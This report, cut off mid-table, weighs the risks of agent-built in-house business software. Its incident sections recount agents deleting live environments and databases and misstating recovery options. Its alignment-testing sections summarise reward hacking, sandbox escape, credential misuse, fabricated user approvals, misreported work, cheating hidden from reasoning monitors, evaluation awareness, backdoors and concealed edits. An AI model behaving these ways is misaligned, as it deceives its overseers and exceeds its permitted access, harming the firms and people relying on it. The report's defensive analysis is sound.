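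| In any application, either every file is faulty or none is | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Faults cluster in the same files. Schreiber and Tippe found 4,241 weaknesses in 861 faulty files, or about five each. If those weaknesses had been scattered at random, about 45% of all the files studied would have had at least one. Sun and colleagues showed that agents can also copy faults from nearby code, which makes files in the same application more alike. At this fault rate, the chance that at least one of 20 files is faulty is therefore probably below 92%, but it could still be several times the chance for a single file.

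Veracode's 44% is a failure rate per coding task, and the tasks cover four categories of vulnerability. Many files in an ordinary application contain no code that could have these vulnerabilities, so a failure rate per task can easily be higher than a fault rate per file.

The rate per application is the most relevant for the company with the expense tool, because an attacker may need only one fault. The rate per file is more useful for estimating how much code would need repair.

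### Whether one-of-a-kind software is safer

When the company cancels its subscription, it replaces a product that many firms use with a program that only it uses. According to an old argument in computer security, this should make the company safer, because a single attack on shared software can work against everyone who runs it. An attacker who spends a month finding a fault in a popular expense product can use it against every customer, while the same month spent on the analyst's tool gives access to one company of 300 people.

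Public records of attacks seem to fit this argument, but they normally leave out faults in private tools, so they would look much the same even if attackers often broke into in-house tools. CyberScoop reports that the security firm VulnCheck identified 495 vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. Nearly a third were in content management systems, which run websites, and almost 14% were in devices that connect company networks to the internet. In both categories, many firms use the same products.

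The opposing argument is that rare software gets very little scrutiny. The analyst's tool has no other customers to report faults, so the first person to find one could be the one who exploits it. Rarity also doesn't protect against a dishonest employee or an attacker already targeting this company.

Agent-built tools may also have more in common than they appear to. They often use the same public libraries and hosted databases, and a small number of AI models write them. If a model tends to leave out a particular check, it may do so in tools for hundreds of unrelated firms.

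There is reasonable evidence that models make the same types of mistake repeatedly. Kahn and Hastings found most of their fault types in scripts from more than one assistant. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes by agents and found a small set of recurring weaknesses, including injection. Improta and colleagues found that code from different models is repetitive and closer in style to other AI code than to human code.

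It is much less clear that different firms end up with the same exploitable fault. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, but their paper reports no measurement of this. Two tools can both have broken access control and still differ so much that an attacker would have to study each one separately. Shared coding habits would mostly help the attacker know what to look for.

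The protection that rarity gives therefore depends on how much effort it takes to study a single target, and AI appears to be reducing that effort. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. If studying a small company's tool takes an hour of computing instead of a month of an expert's time, attackers may pursue targets that were once not worth the trouble.

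Attacks also appear to be getting faster. According to VulnCheck, the time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. CyberScoop calls this figure an average, while *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) calls it a median. Either way, it covers only the small minority of vulnerabilities that someone exploited, and it doesn't show that AI caused the change. Joos also reports that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI's help (1.3%), about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general.

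None of these reports measures attacks on in-house tools, so they can't show whether the company is safer now than it was with the vendor's product. Using a rare tool still spares it from attacks on the popular product it replaced. But the tool has always needed maintenance despite this protection, which weakens as attacks become easier to carry out. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

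## Incident reports from companies

Vulnerability registers leave out in-house tools, so outsiders mostly learn of a failure in one from the firm, its staff or its customers. Their accounts describe actual harm, which tests and audits can only predict. The accounts often differ on the cause, partly because a single failure can have several causes.

Suppose every claim in a company's expense tool disappears overnight. The code may contain a fault that deletes good records along with duplicates. The agent may have had permission to change the live records when a test copy would have been enough. Perhaps nobody reviewed the change before it took effect. If the company had no backup, the deletion is permanent. A more capable agent would mainly help with the fault in the code. The company itself has to restrict permissions, review changes and keep backups.

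### The outage at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour outage in a tool that customers use to track their spending. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live set-up the tool ran on.

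Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a role with the wrong permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

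The two accounts are mostly compatible. In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times' account does not contradict Amazon's point that Kiro's permissions allowed it to. Amazon is right that those permissions would have been dangerous for anyone to have. But "coincidence" is too strong a word if the agent itself chose to delete the environment, because a firm that gives an agent an engineer's permissions depends on the agent's judgement as well as the engineer's. Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer "user error", since it sells these tools, as GeekWire points out.

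After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Engineers could apparently get that access without a colleague's approval before then, which suggests that the lack of review also contributed to the outage.

The Financial Times reported a second AWS outage linked to AI tools. Amazon first told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Outsiders can't check which account is right because AWS never published its internal report on the December outage, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and no fuller account of the second incident has appeared.

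### The disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for an Amazon meeting about the site's problems. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. It also listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. According to the newspaper, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote in the same note that junior and mid-level engineers needed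 a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

Amazon disputed most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems then let the engineer's mistake spread further than they should have. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

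Some of the disagreement may come from counting different incidents. Roytburg reports that the note traced the pattern back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's reply covers outages within about a week. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written", because it includes changes that an engineer types by hand on an agent's advice. But one incident does not establish a trend, and nobody outside Amazon can count the incidents because the note did not specify them. Someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting, possibly to correct a mistake or to avoid embarrassment.

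Job cuts are another proposed explanation for Amazon's problems. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes. Job cuts and AI-assisted changes could also compound each other's effects, since fewer people would have to review more code.

Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule is harder to reconcile with the reporting. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon repeated the denial to Fortune. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, but neither side says so. Other firms therefore shouldn't cite Amazon as requiring senior approval for AI-assisted code. The peer review that AWS introduced after December is a better example, because Amazon itself announced it.

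A smaller company could easily have its own version of the outdated wiki. If the analyst's agent reads last year's expense policy, it may write code that runs without errors but enforces the wrong spending limits. A code reviewer from outside the finance department would have no reason to object.

### Databases that agents deleted

In the best-known case involving a vibe-coded application, from July 2025, Replit's agent deleted an app's live database of executive contacts. Jason Lemkin, a SaaS investor, had spent nine days building the web app with the agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article, based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, that says Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and kept the data there too. The agent that wrote the code could therefore also reach the live records.

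When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent said a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway and, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, wrote that "the rollback did work". According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin believed the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, a user who trusted the agent could have given up on recoverable data.

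Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases, which hold test data, from production databases. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent editing the code. According to NDTV, Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

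Separating the databases is probably the most valuable of these changes because an agent that can reach only test data can't delete the real records, even if it ignores instructions or the user doesn't know the risk. A planning-only mode helps only while somebody has it switched on.

Professional programmers have made similar mistakes. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site and a database with years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. AWS support helped Grigorev recover the data. Grigorev later admitted relying on the agent too much. He had the skills to review its work, but letting it both make and carry out the changes had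 removed checks that should have stopped the deletion.

### Leaks from internal tools and internal work

The most detailed recent account of a failed in-house tool comes from WorkOS, which sells login and user-management services to other software companies. In October 2026, an outsider's AI agent copied customer records from a tool that WorkOS's sales and customer-facing teams used to look up accounts. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) lists the contents as contact details, account histories, product usage data, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls and support discussions. In its first notice, four days earlier, WorkOS said there was no evidence that anyone had reached its production services.

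A security researcher then told WorkOS that the agent, built with a penetration-testing framework called ARTEX, had escaped from an isolated test environment. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to the company's logs, which supports the claim that this agent took the data. Neither WorkOS nor the researcher has publicly explained the escape, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026).

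WorkOS named four gaps in its protections. The tool was reachable from the internet, it accepted a predictable credential meant only for development, it did not limit how quickly a user could request records, and monitoring failed to detect the intrusion in time. The agent first got in on 25 October. WorkOS noticed the intrusion on 30 October, after the bulk copying had ended, because an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

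The case is good evidence about the risks of putting a new front end on existing systems, but not about AI-written code, because WorkOS doesn't say whether people or an AI wrote the tool. The tool combined records from the company's CRM, support and communication systems, so anyone who got into it could read them all. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but not this one. Bot Mutiny reports that WorkOS has since blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools and now tests its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX.

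Agents have also leaked internal information while working on software that was itself secure. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, September 2026) reported that agents had published images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. Developers had asked for before-and-after pictures of a change. GitHub's command-line program could not attach images to a pull request, so the agents put them in new public repositories and linked to them (Heaton, 2026, *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*).

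The security company Glow, which found the images, says 93% of cases were under an employee's personal username, where a check of the company's own GitHub account would miss them. Tools that search code for leaked passwords would miss them too, because they don't read pictures. The developers got what they asked for and saw that it looked right, but had no obvious reason to ask where the images were. This is close to an alignment fault, since they wanted their colleagues to see the screenshots and surely did not want to publish them.

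### What caused each failure

| Case | Fault in the code | Excessive permissions | Missing review | Missing backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS cost tool | None reported | Yes, by Amazon's own account | Probably, since Amazon added peer review afterwards | Not reported |
| Amazon's shop | A faulty deployment in the longest outage, but no AI-written code, according to Amazon | Possibly, since one engineer's mistake spread too far | Disputed | Not reported |
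| Lemkin's app | None reported | Yes, the agent could delete live data | Yes, the agent acted without approval | No, the rollback worked |
| Grigorev's site | No, a setup mistake | Yes, the agent could delete the live site | Yes, by his own account | Unclear, as he needed AWS's help |
| WorkOS's sales tool | The tool accepted a development credential | Yes, the internet could reach it | Probably, as no check stopped the credential from going live | Not relevant to copied data |
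| Published screenshots | None reported | Yes, agents could create public repositories | Yes, nobody checked where the images went | Not relevant to published data |

Excessive permissions are the most consistent cause of these failures. None has been shown to result from a fault in AI-written code, so better programming by the agents would have prevented few of them, if any. The easiest ways to protect the expense tool may be to keep the agent away from live records and to practise restoring a backup.

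Incident reports can miss harm from faulty code. Deleted databases and public images are easy to notice, but a missing approval check could let staff approve their own claims for months without any visible failure. The audits found many faults of that kind. Some faults are also caught before release. According to Nolan, David Loker of CodeRabbit said an AI assistant had written code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems, and that releasing it would have taken down the company's database.

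Explanations of an incident's cause can also differ by source. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) attributes the Grok Build exposures to a flaw in the agent, while Cyberdine Systems, a Swiss web-hosting company, blames the sharing settings. A firm that accepts the wrong explanation may wait for a software fix when it needs to change a setting.

### Why most failures stay private

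None of the published accounts describes an agent-built tool that replaced a commercial product and then failed. Lemkin's app is the clearest case of agent-built software, but the reports don't say that it replaced anything. WorkOS's tool was in-house, but its origin is unknown. Amazon's outages affected systems that professional engineers run for millions of customers. The apps that RedAccess found in May included internal business tools, but Axios did not report which had replaced commercial products.

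This lack of cases is only weak evidence that replacements are safe. Every case above became public for a reason that often wouldn't apply at the company with the expense tool. Shoppers could see that Amazon's site was down, and staff gave the Financial Times details that Amazon had not published. Lemkin and Grigorev wrote about their own losses. WorkOS had to explain to customers why an outsider had their information, and Glow could find the screenshots because they were on the public internet.

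If an expense tool pays a claim twice or loses a month of approvals, the finance department corrects the records and nobody outside the company hears about it. Companies seldom have to disclose errors or outages in internal tools, but they may have to report a leak of personal or customer data. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) includes assessing breach-notification duties among the steps a firm should take after company data reaches a public AI app.

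Comparing public incidents at software vendors with those at firms that build their own tools is also misleading, because a vendor's customers may notice a failure or need to be told about it.

A firm may not know that a failure has occurred. WorkOS, whose business is access control, took five days to detect the intrusion, and an employee found it without the help of an alarm. The analyst's tool may keep no useful log. Even when a firm finds the failure, it may record the cause as user error or a bad setting without noting that an agent wrote the code or made the change.

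Minor failures are even less likely to appear in the news. An anonymous engineer at an enterprise software company told Nolan that much of what less technical staff had built with AI "broke often", and that senior engineers then spent expensive time repairing it. The engineer gave no figures. If this is common, the usual problem with agent-built software may be repair work that no incident database would include.

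The public cases are also a skewed sample. Journalists have reason to pick dramatic failures that involve AI, and security companies benefit from publicising leaks, so AI's part in these cases may look larger than it was. Firms that sell coding agents have an incentive to play it down. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports without knowing how many in-house tools exist and how many have failed.

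A firm can still keep its own record of failures. Amazon says its "Correction of Error" process reviews operational failures whether or not customers noticed them. The 300-person company could do this on a small scale by recording each failure of the expense tool, along with what the agent had permission to do, who had reviewed the change and whether the backup worked. It would then know more about the risks of its own tool than it could learn from any published report.

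## Alignment tests of the agents that do the building

Several of the failures above began when an agent did something its user had not asked for, such as deleting a live database. Individual accidents can't show how often agents behave like this, so AI developers try to measure it. They give a model ordinary-looking work that includes an opportunity to misbehave, and count how often it takes it. Many of the results appear in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

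The most important things to test for in agents that build a firm's own tools are cheating on the checks, using access the task doesn't require, and overstating the quality of their work.

### Passing the checks without doing the job

Suppose the analyst wants claims over £1,000 to need a second signature, and tells the agent to write tests for this rule and keep working until they pass. The agent can't get the rule to work for claims in foreign currencies. It could tell the analyst, or it could delete the foreign-currency test. If it deletes the test, the analyst will see all the remaining tests pass, just as if the rule worked, but a manager could still approve a €5,000 claim alone.

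Researchers call this reward hacking, after the way it can arise in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader accepts a shortcut, the model learns to take it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and that the scoring favoured attempts that guessed one. The habit carried over to new tasks with a login screen, where every model Anthropic tested tried to guess the login details every time. An audit found that about half of the training tasks that involved using a computer screen either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and Anthropic removed those tasks from later training runs until it could improve them.

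Anthropic also used an AI model to screen coding tasks for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. The models attempted to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

The 0.06% figure depends on Anthropic's defences as well as on the model, because it counts only cheats that the grader accepts. The expense tool has no such defences, since only the agent looks at its tests. The attempt rate may therefore be more relevant to the analyst, but it is harder to interpret because, as Anthropic points out, whether a flagged behaviour is bad often depends on the context.

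### Using access beyond the task

The analyst next asks for a report of claims by department. The agent's account can't open the personnel database, where the department names are. The agent finds a password that a personnel officer saved in a shared folder and uses it to fetch the names. The report is correct, but neither the agent nor the analyst had permission to open the database, which also holds salaries and sick leave.

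OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar test. It begins just after a model working in a simulated office has hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outside safeguards that might have stopped the models.

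In another test, a second AI model refused to let the agent run a risky command and told it not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, and Astra never did. The tests differ in other ways too, but the gap between Sol's 64% and 5% suggests that agents are less likely to try to get around a barrier when it comes with an explanation. OpenAI wrote both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned to pass these particular tests.

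OpenAI also tested models in simulated email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. Users get the policy by default.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
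|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakened | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol and a small one to Astra. Even Astra with the policy made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of cases, which matters for a tool that sends payment instructions to a bank. OpenAI designed these tasks to be confusing, so an agent should go wrong less often in routine work, but an analyst's instructions can also be ambiguous.

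#### Faulty sandboxes

Companies often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Sandboxes can have gaps, so Anthropic built a test called Siren to see what its models do when they find one. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

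*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 0.6% to 1.6% of more than 1,700 scenarios, the newest models used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The rate was 12.7% for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

A separate Anthropic test of over 1,800 scenarios showed a similar improvement. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Only approved organisations can use Mythos, but the result is relevant to ordinary firms because anyone can use Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse.

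The wording of the instructions affected the Siren results more than pressure did. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed how often models reached outside by at most six percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or instructions to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. An analyst who writes "you have full access, do whatever you need" may therefore encourage the agent to overstep.

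Clear rules, by contrast, made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox, depending on the model. Anthropic named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, one of which was to stop and say so if the model needed something it did not have. The analyst could write rules like these without knowing how to program, though somebody still has to fix the gaps in the sandbox.

#### Agents that deal with other agents

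An agent may also come across instructions its user never approved. OpenAI gave models a browsing task with a simulated message board, which contained messages that encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed them. OpenAI revised this test repeatedly to provoke the behaviour, so Sol's figures shouldn't be taken as estimates of how often it would behave this way in an office.

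Agents can also mislead the helper agents they start. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found a case in which a helper refused to post a code review because the user had not asked it directly. Fable 5.1 started another helper and gave it the order in the user's name, claiming that the user had written the comments, when the user had only typed "post". An automatic check blocked the command. If the analyst's agent hands parts of the job to helpers, the analyst may never see what the agent tells them.

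### Reporting work as better than it is

Suppose the analyst asks the agent to test the second-signature rule on 20 old claims. The agent tries five, hits an error on the sixth and reports that the rule worked on all 20. A programmer could check the test log or rerun the claims, but the analyst has to rely mostly on the agent's report.

Anthropic screened training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a set of tasks shared by several models, it flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The screen catches only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

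OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to provoke false reports, including claims that the model had checked something when it hadn't. With both models at their highest reasoning effort, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the task required a search tool that was not working, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

A more worrying example also comes from Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1. A system required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation of approval that the user had never written. Anthropic saw cases of this general kind, where the model worked around a restriction to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The expense tool needs approvals too, and a record of approval proves little if the agent can write it. The company should collect approvals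 through a system that the agent can't edit.

#### When training hides the shortcut

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model in training for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to leave the plans out of its reasoning but often kept cheating.

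The penalty had partly taught the model to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning, and the researchers advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on that reasoning. Firms that use coding agents don't train them, but they do read the agents' explanations, and an explanation that mentions no shortcuts is weak evidence that the agent took none.

Models' written reasoning may also be getting less useful to developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, though this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection.

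### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, gives the reasons for OpenAI's decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

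Gangwar's headline, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), is more dramatic than Jain's description, which could cover anything from a serious lie to an overstated progress report. Jain's comparison with the earlier model also doesn't show how often either problem occurred.

The case shows that alignment tests can stop a release, at some commercial cost, and that newer models aren't always better behaved. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but the next version was less honest and less careful about permission, even though it was better at finishing long tasks without help. A firm whose agent gets a new model should repeat its own checks, because the new model may behave differently when it maintains tools that the old one maintained safely.

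### Corrupted training data

All of these behaviours can develop without anyone intending them, but someone could also cause bad behaviour on purpose by corrupting a model's training data. The model might then misbehave, or write weaker code, only in certain circumstances. Developers filter this data, but much of it comes from the public internet and some comes from other AI models.

Filters can miss corrupted data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a model can pick up another model's bad behaviour from data that contains no visible trace of it, though only when both models share the same base model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that planting a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, took about as many corrupted documents in a large model as in a small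 one, so the large model's extra clean training data gave little protection.

A backdoor can also affect code. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave another. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. None of these experiments shows that anyone has corrupted a commercial coding agent.

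The company with the expense tool could not easily tell if someone had trained its agent to write weak code in certain circumstances. It can't inspect the training data, and a trial of the agent would look normal unless it happened to include those circumstances. Any resulting fault would probably look like the ordinary ones that auditors find in most AI-built applications, so the company's best protection is to look for faults in the code whatever their origin.

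### From test scenarios to office software

Any of these percentages would be hard to turn into a rate for in-house tools. Some features of the tests make agents look worse than they would in an office. Siren and OpenAI's workplace tests are designed to tempt or confuse the model, and both developers switched off safeguards that their customers normally have.

Other features could make agents look better. Models increasingly recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 apparently let this awareness influence a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts in a behavioural audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the 3.1% figure is too low.

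Test awareness probably doesn't explain most of the recent improvement. In the same kind of audit, the test-awareness figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in 12.7% of Siren scenarios, while Opus 5.5 did so in at most 1.6%. This comparison isn't conclusive because the awareness figures come from the audit, not from Siren.

Tests also cover only some of the conditions in which agents work. Anthropic says its automated audit may have blind spots in several areas, including very long tasks, work with other agents, languages other than English, and impossible tasks. An agent that maintains the expense tool for a year could encounter all four.

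#### The case for concern

Agents often have more access than their tasks need. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Anthropic has staff and software to monitor what its agents do. The 300-person company probably has neither, and may give its agent similar access to its own systems.

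An agent can also create security risks that remain after its task ends. OpenAI simulated how Astra would handle more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Serious problems were rare, and about half as common as with Sol, but Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated processes broader permissions than they needed. If it granted excess permissions in the expense tool, they would remain there for an attacker or a later agent to use.

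In the analyst's project, the same model writes the code, the tests and the explanation. In a software team, different people often write these and may notice each other's mistakes. If the model misunderstands the second-signature rule, it will write incorrect code, probably write tests that check for the wrong thing, and describe the result as correct in its explanation. A separate review by the same model may help less than it seems to, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded work slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written it.

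A low failure rate can still produce several failures a year if agents complete many tasks. If a firm's agents completed 5,000 tasks a year and misreported 0.18% of them, the firm would receive nine false reports. The real number could be much higher or lower, because training episodes differ from office tasks. If nobody reads the code or the logs, the firm might not discover any of the false reports.

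#### The case against

The measured rates of serious misconduct are low, and most have fallen from one generation of models to the next. Simple measures reduce them further. According to Faisal, when Anthropic combined clear rules, a way for the model to report gaps in the sandbox, and an automatic check on its actions, models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of Siren scenarios, and misuse fell to zero in five of the six models.

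Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The argument is about high-stakes settings and catastrophic harm, so it doesn't rule out an agent that occasionally damages a company's records. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Most known faults in agent-built software have more ordinary explanations. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, agents mostly left out security rules that nobody had stated, and they applied many of them once asked for production-ready code. This pattern fits carelessness much better than an attempt to cause harm. Some faults fall between the two, as when an agent notes a risk but delivers the code anyway.

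OpenAI also attributes misaligned behaviour in coding to fairly mundane causes: agents are overeager to finish the task and read the user's instructions too permissively. An overeager agent can still delete a year of claims, but a firm can do a lot to prevent this by limiting the agent's access and telling it when to ask. Those measures would be less reliable against an agent that was trying to do damage.

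On balance, the evidence supports planning for agents that sometimes overstep or exaggerate, but it gives much less reason to expect agents that work against the firm.

### Whether an agent has sabotaged a firm's tool

There are no published cases of an agent deliberately sabotaging a firm's in-house tool. In the incident reports of deleted databases, the agents seem to have been trying to do their assigned work and made mistakes.

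The most serious documented misconduct took place during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

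The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. These cases show that agents can harm outsiders while pursuing an assigned goal. But the models had been asked to attack something, which is a very different task from building internal software such as an expense form.

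At least one model has also concealed its actions. Adaptive Security, a security vendor, quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which edited files it had no permission to change and then kept the edits out of the change history. This happened in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. It was closer to covering up a shortcut than to sabotage, but firms rely on the change history to investigate failures.

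Developers have looked for worse behaviour in more recent models and have not found it. Anthropic monitored Fable 5.1 inside the company and detected no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the test's own equipment. Sol cheated this way in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did, though OpenAI warns that this is limited evidence about how they behave on other tasks.

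The lack of documented sabotage in ordinary firms is weaker evidence, because few of them could recognise it. If the expense tool lets staff approve their own claims, the missing check looks the same whether the agent forgot it or left it out on purpose. The company can fix the tool without knowing which happened, but to find out, an investigator would need the analyst's instructions, a log of the agent's actions that the agent could not alter, and preferably the agent's written reasoning.

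## What contracts and laws say about who answers for a fault

If employees' bank details leak from the expense tool, the employees may want compensation, a regulator may want an explanation, and the company will want someone else to share the cost. The contracts and laws that decide these matters mostly treat the leak the same way whether the agent that built the tool was careless or misaligned.

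### Three sets of terms

Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), last updated on 1 June, is a useful example of a SaaS contract because it is public and detailed. Salesforce's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), revised in April, adds terms on personal data. Businesses that use Claude as a coding agent accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which took effect on 17 June 2025, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

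The table compares these terms with the position of a firm that builds its own tool. An indemnity is a promise to pay for legal claims that outsiders bring against the other party.

| | Salesforce as vendor | Anthropic as the agent's provider | The firm as its own developer |
|---|---|---|---|
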